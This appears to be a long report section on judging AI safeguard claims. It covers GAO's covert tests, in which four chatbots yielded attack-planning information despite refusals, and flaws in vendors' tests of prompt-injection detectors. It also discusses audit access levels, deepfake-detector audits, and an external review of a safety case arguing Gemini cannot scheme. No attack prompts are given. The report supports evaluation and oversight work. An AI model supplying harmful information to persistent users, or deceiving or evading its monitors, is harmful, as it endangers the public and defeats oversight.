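A safeguard can act at the right moment, more than once, and still fail to control the outcome. In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would give out information that could help someone plan an attack. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's November 2026 page on the results, the requests triggered safeguards on all four services, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. All four still produced usable information in under 12 hours. GAO did not publish its prompts or methods.

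Safeguards look much more effective when replies are counted one at a time than when they are judged by whether the investigators got the information they wanted. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes Kevin Walsh of GAO on one company's account of more than 300 of the prompts. The company told him that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and a third to something less harmful than the investigators had asked for. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," Walsh said, "so in this case, those safeguards didn't work."

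OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and judged that three fell short of its policies, so by its own count about 99% were acceptable. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's commentary on the tests, points out that the safeguards would have scored well in a review based on refusal rates. But a few harmful replies can be enough for someone seeking dangerous information, if together they contain what he wants.

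If each request to a chatbot had a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply, independently of the others, 300 requests would produce at least one harmful reply 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Requests in a real conversation are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a safeguard can work on 99% of requests and still fail with nearly every persistent user. For a chatbot, the harmful event in the deployment coverage formula should therefore usually be a user's whole attempt to get a harmful reply, even if it runs over several conversations.

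Some of the companies responded too late. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended, and that two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors had caused the removals. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* also describes two services that removed information they had already given the investigators. A company could record the suspension or a removal as an action against misuse, even though the investigators already had the information.

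The tests have limits. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO accepted Anthropic's points that the results were a snapshot, that so few trials couldn't yield statistically significant findings, and that nobody should use them to rank the services. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details came from where. Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't measured what a person could have achieved without a chatbot. This objection matters for estimating how much danger the chatbots add, but it matters less for judging the safeguards, which failed to withhold the information.

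All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI ran the same requests through a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that it refused those that had produced the three faulty replies, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The results also can't be used to grade a particular filter. GAO tested complete services, which combine the model's own refusals, separate filters and account checks, and its findings don't show which of these failed.

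### The vendor's reply

A vendor can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that customers control the configuration. The bank decides which invoices go through the filter, whether the filter blocks or only reports, and who reads the alerts. It would be unfair to blame the filter's vendor for the 100 invoices that the bank never sent through it. Customers may also have legitimate reasons to want weaker monitoring. Ansari notes that OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse, but offers options that leave out customers' content or keep no data. A company that handles confidential records might well choose one of these.

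If customers decide whether the filter blocks the documents it flags, the vendor doesn't know what share of attacks its product stops. It can say, "In our test, the filter flagged 80% of the malicious documents it received." It can also say that the filter, when set to block, holds a flagged document before the assistant reads it. A reviewer can check that. To say "Our filter stops 80% of malicious invoices", the vendor would need results from the customer's installation, for example from an acceptance test. A vendor that uses words such as "stops", "prevents" and "protects against" is making a claim about the outcome when it has measured only detection, which is one of the steps that lead to it.

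The reply also leaves out the vendor's own decisions, such as the default settings, which many customers will never change. If a filter arrives in report-only mode, or checks only text that the developer has marked, the vendor should say so next to the percentage. It should disclose false alarms there too, because a vendor whose product raises hundreds of them a day shares the blame when a customer leaves a real alert unread.

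## How a vendor's own tests can overstate detection

A vendor's claim that "our filter flagged 80% of the attacks in our test" covers only that test, which may have been easy. The vendor usually chooses the cases, labels them, sets the detector's sensitivity and decides which results to publish. Any of these choices can raise the detection rate without improving the detector, even if the vendor is honest.

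### Test data that resemble the training data

Most AI detectors are models that learn from labelled examples. Developers typically collect a large set of these, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. Because the training and test examples come from the same sources, a detector can score well by learning what each source looks like, even though it has never seen the test examples.

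*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Some contained only attacks, and others only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A detector that learns to recognise Enron emails can label them harmless without learning anything about attacks.

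Fomin first tested his detectors in the usual way. He then left one whole dataset out of the training, tested on that dataset, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. He scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For his main detector, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. The drop in accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector labels correctly, varied a lot between datasets:

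| Dataset | Accuracy when training included other prompts from it | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use somewhat different sets of prompts, so the differences between them are approximate. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved the cause, and when he removed 14 of the misleading cues he identified, the result hardly changed. Still, a vendor could truthfully say it never tested on a training example and yet publish a figure 20 points higher than a customer with a new kind of traffic would get.

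### Easy and familiar attacks

Some test sets contain attacks that almost any detector would catch. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines two public benchmarks for detecting AI agents under an attacker's control. In one, the text came from templates, and in the other, the attacks used fixed strings of words. A detector could separate attacks from harmless cases almost perfectly by these surface features, but a real attacker can use different words. Only one detector still worked when the researchers moved from one benchmark to the other. It ignored the wording and judged whether each of the agent's actions served the user's request.

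A large number of easy cases can also hide poor results on a few hard ones. In test results from July 2026, NeuralTrust, a company that makes filters for language models, reports that its detector for instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other documents caught 99.8% of 11,149 attacks. Two sources supplied 94% of those attacks, and the detector caught every attack from both. It caught only 81.1% of the 53 attacks planted in web pages for agents that use a browser. The 81.1% is more relevant to a company that runs such an agent, although 53 cases is a small sample. NeuralTrust published this breakdown and pointed out the weak result.

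### A threshold chosen on the test

A detector usually gives each case a score and flags the cases above a threshold. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.70 flags 84 of 100 attacks. The vendor notices that six of the missed attacks scored between 0.66 and 0.70 and no harmless case did. It lowers the threshold to 0.66 and reports 90% detection with no extra false alarms. But the lack of harmless cases in that range may be luck, and a new test might include several.

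In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate their own detector and criticise vendors that choose a separate threshold for each dataset or don't publish their thresholds. A customer has to choose a threshold before knowing which attacks will arrive, so Goehausen and Sousa use the same threshold on 16 public datasets.

When comparing their detector with competitors, they chose thresholds on the test cases to match each competitor's false-positive rate. They call this "double-dipping" and say it slightly overstates their results. They also say their headline result avoids the problem because its threshold came from separate data, but elsewhere they describe choosing that threshold on the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold and 12,111 cases, any overstatement is probably small.

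Setting the threshold on separate data doesn't help much if those data are unlike real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports results for 20 combinations of a detector and a language model, with each threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated dataset. On prompts from real users, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. With only 200 prompts to set each threshold, some excess would occur by chance, but most of the rates were too high for chance to explain. To get back to 5%, a customer would have to raise the threshold and would then catch fewer attacks.

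Fomin found that his main detector, with the threshold fixed at 0.5, wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts and 17.4% of Enron emails. A vendor that measured false alarms only on Dolly could advertise a much lower rate than a company might see if its staff mostly send emails.

### Inputs left out and inputs counted repeatedly

Vendors often leave out inputs that their product doesn't support. Copyleaks (2026), which sells an AI-text detector, tested its latest version only on English texts of more than 350 characters, because the product doesn't accept shorter ones. It states both limits. But suppose a publisher receives 1,000 machine-written texts, 200 of which are product descriptions below the minimum length. If the detector catches 99% of the other 800, it catches 792, or 79% of the total.

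The same problem affects comparisons between filters. Two of the filters that Fomin tested can't read the format used to describe an agent's tools to a model, so he left their results for attacks on agents blank. An average over the remaining categories would hide that these two filters give a company no protection against attacks on its agent.

Vendors can also make a test look larger by adding altered copies of its cases. NeuralTrust tested its jailbreak detector on 21,600 prompts, half of them attacks. It then applied ten kinds of alteration, such as typing errors, missing accents and look-alike letters, and says this expanded the test to about 129,600 inputs. That total equals the original 21,600 prompts plus ten altered copies of each of the 10,800 attacks.

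Testing altered copies of attacks is a good way to find out whether small changes defeat a detector, and NeuralTrust found that they hardly ever did for jailbreaks. Most alterations made the detector more likely to flag an attack. But the copies aren't separate attacks, so the larger number of tests adds much less evidence than it seems to. If NeuralTrust altered only the attacks, which seems likely from the arithmetic, the stress test also can't show whether the detector flags messages from ordinary customers who make typing errors or leave out accents.

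### Workado and the 98% claim

A detector can be very good at one task and poor at a related one. In Fomin's tests, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 27.4% of instructions hidden in documents. If Meta advertised the first figure as the detection rate for "AI attacks" in general, most customers would misunderstand it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case over a claim of this kind against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado sold an AI-text detector, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. Workado said on its website that the detector could predict with 98.3% accuracy whether a text was written by a person or by an AI program such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard. It also said that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

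According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor trained the model behind the product. Two students in Norway, Sivesind and Winje, had made it for a bachelor's thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, their description of the project, reports 98.2% accuracy on such abstracts and labels the result "in-domain". They also put "academic" in the model's name, so the limit to academic text was easy to see.

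The students tested the model on other text too. The FTC's case depends on the difference between these results:

| What the students measured | Result in the complaint |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text, which Workado advertised | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text detected | 53.2% |

The FTC reasoned that Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain text, which differs from research abstracts. Workado also advertised the detector for the output of several AI programs, though the model was trained only on ChatGPT's. Workado hadn't tested the detector under these conditions, and the students' results for non-academic text were far lower than it claimed. The FTC therefore alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it at the time. To show that Workado lacked evidence,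 the FTC doesn't have to establish the detector's true accuracy.

The 53.2% figure is a detection rate, the share of AI-written texts that the model flagged. In its press release, the FTC called it the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content and quoted an official who said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss, however, would also wrongly flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model was right about roughly 96% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8), and its main fault was missing AI text. The FTC also attributed the figure to "independent testing", but the students who did the testing, though independent of Workado, were testing their own model.

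These are all allegations from the FTC's complaint, which the agency issues when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. Workado settled without admitting or denying them, apart from the facts that gave the FTC jurisdiction, so no court ruled on the evidence. The "Findings" section of the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, covers only the company's identity, the FTC's jurisdiction and the public interest in the case, and does not find that the 98% claim was false.

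The order allows Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if they are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. The FTC defines this as tests or other expert evidence that qualified people produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. Workado must also keep records of how it prevented overlap between training and test data and why the test data suit the expected uses, which would help an investigator check for two of the problems described above. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, and the order normally lasts 20 years.

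Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require third-party testing of Workado's detector. The FTC declined, replying that the order was already adequate and that the evidence may include independent testing. Workado can therefore rely on its own tests if they are good enough.

Customers may not see that evidence either. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement that Workado post a statement of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order still refers by name to a provision on public statements, but doesn't contain one.

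### DKnownAI Guard against three competitors

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li et al., April 2026) compared a filter called DKnownAI Guard with three better-known products and ranked it first on both measures. All the researchers work at Beijing Caizhi Tech. They don't say who owns DKnownAI Guard and they declare no interests, but they call an earlier evaluation of the product "our previous work", and the title of that earlier paper describes the product's underlying model as proprietary. The comparison is best treated as a vendor's test unless the company shows otherwise.

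| Product | Harmful cases flagged (of 852) | Harmless cases passed (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

The researchers drew 1,018 cases at random from eight public datasets, which is better than picking them by hand. But they chose the datasets, and the original labels in all eight marked every case as harmful. They then relabelled the cases and decided that 166 posed no real threat. They don't say who did the relabelling, how many people judged each case or how often the labellers disagreed.

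The labels matter because DKnownAI Guard's leads are small. It beat AWS by one case among the harmless cases and Lakera by ten among the harmful ones. The harmless cases were also all borderline, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't show how often any of the four products would interrupt ordinary work.

The researchers also applied a stricter rule to Lakera than to Azure. They counted a case as flagged by Azure if it gave any harm category a severity above zero, but for Lakera they counted only high-confidence results. A looser rule might have given Lakera more detections and more false alarms. Lakera Guard flagged 12.7% of the harmless cases in this test and 81.9% of those in the jailbreak tests by Waibl and colleagues, with the same detection rate in both, so either test alone would give a buyer a very incomplete picture of the product.

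Li and colleagues publish the raw counts and the rule for each product, so readers can see these weaknesses. The top products' scores are too close for their ranking to be useful. The gap of 107 harmful cases between DKnownAI Guard and Azure is harder to dismiss, but it still depends on the researchers' labels and choice of datasets.

### What NeuralTrust discloses

NeuralTrust is more open about its methods. It says it tested its hidden-instruction detector and topic classifiers on held-out parts of their own training data. The same arrangement inflated the results in Fomin's study, so the detector's 99.8% is probably too high for unfamiliar traffic. Finding out by how much would require a test on other data. NeuralTrust also acknowledges a "home-field advantage" over AWS and Azure, because it built the jailbreak and toxicity tests around its own threat definitions, and it calls the comparison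 indicative.

The claims at the top of the report are less careful. They include the 99.8% without the warning about training data. They also put NeuralTrust 18 percentage points ahead of AWS on jailbreaks "at matched false-positive rates", but the report's own results show that the rates weren't matched. NeuralTrust detected 92.0% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and AWS detected 74.1% with a rate of 0.0%. Out of 10,800 harmless prompts, that is about 250 false alarms for NeuralTrust and at most a handful for AWS. Even at the strictest setting reported, NeuralTrust's rate was 2.1%. It may well detect more jailbreaks than AWS at an equal false-positive rate, but these figures can't show it.

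### Two test teams in one company

Two Copyleaks departments, data science and quality assurance, test the company's detector. Each uses its own data and tools and has no access to the other's evaluation. The company says this separation makes the results "unbiased, objective, and accurate". In the September 2026 test, the data science team found that the detector caught 98.9% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human ones. The quality assurance team found rates of 99.4% and 0.3%.

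The separation is useful because one team's results may reveal that the other team's data contain mislabelled texts or resemble the training data too closely. Copyleaks also says that when the quality assurance team finds errors, it sends the developers an analysis of the causes but not the texts themselves. This makes it harder for the developers to train the next version on the test texts.

But the two teams are independent only of each other. Both work for Copyleaks, which sells the detector, so this is still first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms. They tested within the same limits of language and length, and the company decides what to publish. If both teams draw on similar sources, they will share blind spots, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it appears. Copyleaks encourages users to run their own tests, and a customer with unusual texts has good reason to do so.

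### Why vendors test their own products anyway

Vendors have information that outsiders usually lack. Researchers such as Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, can compare finished AI-text detectors, but they would need access to the training data to check whether it overlaps with the test cases. A vendor can also see which errors its product makes in customers' systems when customers agree to share them.

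Self-testing is also fast. Copyleaks published its results 18 days after the test date. NeuralTrust runs its benchmark on every retrained model and releases only those that beat the previous version. An outside review of every version would be slow and expensive, so without internal tests customers would receive untested updates.

Another reason is confidentiality, since a bank can't freely hand its customers' messages to a reviewer. NeuralTrust says it sorts its detectors' mistakes into categories and generates new examples of each kind to train on, so it doesn't have to log what users wrote. It reports that one of its classifiers wrongly flagged about 5% of short transactional messages until this method reduced the rate to zero.

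A benchmark that is useful for developing a tool can overstate detection when the vendor also uses it for advertising. If the vendor keeps only the versions that score higher on the benchmark, it will gradually select models that suit that benchmark, and the score may rise faster than protection does. The vendor can reduce this problem by setting aside some cases that developers never use to choose between versions, and publishing the score on those cases.

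## What an independent technical review establishes

When outsiders review a tool, they can choose the test cases, label them and set the threshold, so the vendor has much less influence over the result. But a buyer learns little from hearing only that a product "passed an independent review", because the reviewers may have spent six months examining the source code or a few hours reading marketing material.

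### What fixes the meaning of a result

A reader needs six details to interpret a result. For the bank's invoice filter, a usable report might give them like this:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim examined | The filter flags at least 80% of invoices that contain hidden instructions |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, default threshold, blocking switched on |
| Criteria | At least 80% of harmful invoices flagged, at most 1% of harmless ones |
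| Access | The working product and its settings, but not the training data |
| Period | 1 to 19 June 2026 |
| Work done | 500 harmful and 2,000 harmless invoices, in English and Portuguese |

The meaning of a review's verdict depends on the conditions under which reviewers tested the tool. For example, reviewers who tested it only at its default threshold can't vouch for how it performs at a bank that has raised the threshold to get fewer false alarms.

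The version tested is hard to identify when a product runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can replace the model without customers noticing. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) compares commercial deepfake detectors, which look for faked images, video or sound. Their makers update them regularly, and the paper gives a date for each test, such as 15 September 2025 for one company's image detector and 18 September for its video detector. For a closed product, the test date may be the closest an outsider can get to a version number.

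Scoring criteria can also change the result. Some deepfake detectors return a middle label as well as "real" and "fake". In *Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models*, a test on viral media, the detection rate varied widely depending on how the researchers counted the label "Suspicious". Reviewers should decide how to count such labels before they see the results, and publish the rule.

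Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a narrow review for a broader endorsement when it leaves out major risks. She wants reports to state who did the assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Desai runs an assessment firm and gains from demand for careful reviews, but NTIA reached much the same view from public comments. NTIA considers disclosure of scope and method especially important while audits vary widely and lack standard benchmarks.

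### Four conclusions that readers confuse

A favourable review may support any of four conclusions, and each needs different evidence:

| Conclusion | What reviewers examine | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The documents are coherent | The vendor's descriptions, policies and test reports | The method they describe may not work |
| The design could work | The technical details, and the attacks the tool would face | The product may not match the design, or the customer may not have switched it on |
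| The control is present | The installed product and its settings | It may perform badly, or someone may have switched it on that morning |
| The control worked over a period | Records from the period, plus cases with known answers | Conditions may change afterwards |

Suppose the vendor writes that its filter scans every invoice before the AI assistant reads it and holds any that contain instructions. Reviewers can check whether the vendor's other documents are consistent with this claim. To judge the design, they have to ask whether the filter could recognise an instruction hidden in, say, a scanned image. To confirm that the control is present, they have to inspect the bank's own system and send an invoice through it. Reviewers cannot learn from these checks how many malicious invoices the filter caught between January and March.

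The last conclusion is the one most buyers want, but reviewers can't draw it from activity logs alone. The logs may show that the filter ran every day for three months, but reviewers would still need cases with known answers to count its misses.

Questions about a review often combine these conclusions. For example, NTIA suggests that an audit should ask whether a system's processes, controls and performance are as claimed. A reviewer might confirm the processes by reading the documents but would have to run the system to confirm its performance, so a single "yes" wouldn't show how the reviewer checked each part.

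### The four AI Assurance Levels

Some conclusions require access that only the company can give. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. As the levels rise, they check more for themselves and eventually allow for the possibility that the company is lying.

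| Level | Time | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
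| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues called the costs loose estimates. They judged AAL-1 achievable at the time, AAL-2 achievable by early to mid-2026 with some investment, AAL-3 very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible.

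The sample conclusions for each level show what the extra access lets auditors check. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of queries, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for a particular launch. AAL-2 auditors also check that the model they examine is the one customers use. At AAL-1, auditors would mostly have to take the company's word on these points.

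The levels are for audits of whole companies, so a review of one filter doesn't fit them exactly, but the same limits on access apply. If reviewers can only query a filter, they can measure how often it catches their test attacks, but they can't find out whether the vendor trained it on those attacks or whether staff skipped a check before release.

Some AI companies have recently offered outsiders more than this. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch), the six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators have less access, and some do only narrow reviews. In November,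 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The term "embedded evaluator" therefore doesn't reliably indicate what a reviewer could see.

### The FakeFinder audit

An audit of a deepfake detector called FakeFinder shows what reviewers can find when they can read the code and question the developers. FakeFinder came from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. It runs a video through six models built by other teams and displays their predictions together. Brennen and Ashley audited their colleagues' tool between July and September 2021 and describe the process in *What happened when we audited a deepfake detection tool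 called FakeFinder*.

They took their criteria from an AI ethics framework for the US intelligence community. Three months was too short to answer all its questions, so they picked four sections and looked at the tool from four perspectives:

- For ethics, they imagined one use, an intelligence analyst sorting through videos, and asked who might be harmed. They interviewed the developers and consulted outsiders, including a lawyer and a media ethicist.
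- For user experience, they looked at how the tool presents its results.
- For bias, they compared error rates for people of different races and sexes.
- For cybersecurity, they looked for ways to break into the software.

Brennen and Ashley's main finding was that FakeFinder "is actually a 'face swap' detector". A face swap puts one person's face onto another person's movements, and is only one way to fake a video. Five of the six models had done well in a contest run by Facebook, and their makers had trained them on the contest's videos. Brennen and Ashley believe that every fake in that training set was a face swap and that the organisers hadn't told the contestants. Users couldn't learn this from FakeFinder's documentation or screens either. An analyst could therefore upload a video faked in another way, see a low score, and take it as evidence that the video was real.

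The auditors found this problem by asking what "fake" had meant in the training data. A high detection rate on face swaps would not have revealed it. FakeFinder's models may still have learned to catch some other kinds of fake, because the contest's final test included other manipulations, such as altered frame rates. Brennen and Ashley say they can't tell which. Finding out would require testing the tool on labelled examples of each kind.

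The bias tests were narrower than the audit as a whole. BNH.AI, a law firm that specialises in AI risk, tested only two of the six models, on a small set of the contest's videos. One model was much less accurate on test data than on its training data. The other wrongly flagged real videos of East Asian faces more than six times as often as those of White faces. IQT Labs recommended testing the other four models. Summaries can easily omit this limit. For example, a slide on the scope of the bias audit, from a presentation on the Philadelphia Fed (2022) website, names the model only as the "FakeFinder deep fake detector".

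The security work also had limits, which IQT Labs' *A deep dive into the cybersecurity portion of our FakeFinder audit* describes. Ashley read the code by hand and found a serious flaw that could have let an attacker take over the system. But customers could set up the tool's many parts in more ways than the team could check, so the team examined only the setup in FakeFinder's instructions. A different setup might have other weaknesses.

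Brennen and Ashley call this an internal audit. They worked for the organisation that had built the tool, so in ISO/IEC's terms it was a first-party assessment. BNH.AI's tests probably count as first-party too, because it was advising IQT Labs. The auditors still published serious criticism of their colleagues' work, though that may have been easier with a free prototype than with a product the company needed to sell. The audit is good evidence of what technical scrutiny can find, but it can't show how a maker and a fully independent reviewer would handle a dispute.

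Deepfake detectors are still not dependable. CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025) reports that none of the 16 leading detectors assessed could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) add in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* that few evaluations yet cover the publicly accessible tools people use to check media.

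### The outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Reviewers with far less access can still find important problems. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, DeepMind argued that the model was incapable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

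Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Their only contact with Google DeepMind was to clarify the main claim before they started and to let the company comment on a draft. They worked from published material, and none of the steps they list involved testing the model.

The reviewers first had to establish what the company was claiming. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so they wrote their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. It also didn't make clear whether "the model" included the tools and memory that staff might connect to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

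Barrett and colleagues then examined Google DeepMind's argument that a misaligned AI would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight already stops people who lack such stealth. They looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but they put CrowdStrike's damage at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how an AI with bad aims would behave, but they weaken the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

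The reviewers found that Google DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model didn't reliably show the relevant abilities in these tests, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use.

In terms of the four conclusions, the reviewers assessed whether the documents were coherent and whether the argument could work. They couldn't establish which controls Google had in place or how well those controls had worked. They showed that the published argument didn't justify the confidence a high-stakes decision would need, but not that Gemini was unsafe. That standard may have been too strict, because they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They praised the document as unusually explicit, and its openness made their criticism possible.

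### How much a pass should change belief

Barrett and colleagues weighed each piece of evidence by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A buyer can judge a passed review the same way. If a weak product would have been almost as likely to pass as a good one, the pass is little evidence that the product is good.

Suppose 200 vendors each make a claim about their product, and half the claims are true. Before any review, a buyer should give each claim a 50% chance of being true. Two imaginary reviews both pass 90% of true claims, but they differ in how many false ones they let through:

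| | True claims that pass (of 100) | False claims that pass (of 100) | Chance that a claim is true after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding review | 90 | 30 | 90 ÷ 120 = 75% |
| Easy review | 90 | 80 | 90 ÷ 170 = 53% |

Passing the demanding review raises the buyer's confidence in a claim from 50% to 75%, while passing the easy one raises it only to 53%. Failing the easy review changes the buyer's confidence more than passing it does. The easy review fails 10 true claims and 20 false ones, so a claim that fails it has a 33% chance of being true. A claim that fails the demanding review has a 12.5% chance of being true.

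A buyer's confidence in a claim after a review also depends on their confidence before it. If a vendor says its filter catches practically every attack, a buyer might reasonably start with 10% confidence in that claim. A pass from the demanding review would then raise that confidence only to 25% (0.09 ÷ 0.36).

A second review can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If confidence is 75% after the first review, passing an equally demanding second one would raise it to 90%. But the second review would add almost nothing if both teams used the same public dataset and the vendor had tuned the product to it.

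The pass rates in these examples are invented, and buyers will rarely know the real ones. Barrett and colleagues declined to put numbers on their evidence because the estimates would have been too subjective and the evidence overlapped. Buyers can still judge roughly which kind of review they have. If the reviewers only reran the vendor's test on the vendor's data, a filter that fails on unfamiliar traffic would pass about as often as one that works everywhere, so a pass is little evidence that the filter works on unfamiliar traffic. If the reviewers chose new cases and searched for attacks that the filter misses, a weak filter would be much more likely to fail.

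These percentages also apply only to the claim that the reviewers examined, so a pass on English invoices says little about Portuguese ones.

### What a pass leaves open

Some categories will usually remain untested. In *Fit for Purpose?*, for example, some commercial detectors rejected part of the test samples. Companies may also submit their best product, which can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", where auditors correctly find that a flagship system is under control but do not examine a riskier version, perhaps one built for a single customer.

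The result may also stop applying when the vendor changes the product. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because a company can relax a threshold or replace a safety filter without changing the underlying model. They propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on and withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer hold. Desai describes a new scheme for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. That would catch many changes, but a vendor that updates its product monthly could still release two or three versions between tests.

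A review's findings also may not apply to other installations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to ensure results are informative much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system and then to several agents working together.

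A second bank that buys the invoice filter can use part of the first bank's review. If it runs the same version at the same threshold and receives similar invoices, the detection rate should be roughly the same. But it has to check for itself whether all its invoices reach the filter, and whether anyone holds the payment when the filter raises an alert.

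## How an adversarial review of a detector is carried out

An adversarial review is an independent technical review that searches for cases the tool should catch but misses. Such reviews have no agreed standard procedure, but reviewers should settle the claim, the cases and the settings before they see the tool's results, because afterwards they can easily adjust all three to fit. The example here is the invoice filter that the bank bought.

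### Preparing the test

Suppose the vendor advertises "comprehensive protection against prompt injection". No test result could contradict that, so the reviewers restate it in testable terms, for example, that version 4.2, at its default threshold, flags at least 80% of invoices with hidden instructions and at most 1% of harmless ones. They ask the vendor to accept this wording before testing starts so that the vendor can't dismiss a poor result by saying the claim wasn't about invoices.

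The reviewers then list the threats the filter would face, without looking at the vendor's list. If the vendor overlooked a threat when it built the product, it probably left that threat off its list too, and a test based on that list would miss it. The reviewers can work from the bank's past incidents and its payment process, and compare the two lists once theirs is finished.

Public lists of harm categories may not suit the purpose either. Waibl and colleagues wrote their own list of 11 categories for their BELLS-O benchmark because they found the existing lists too detailed, incomplete or lopsided. Some lists had several entries for cyber attacks but put assault, drug offences and harassment into a single entry.

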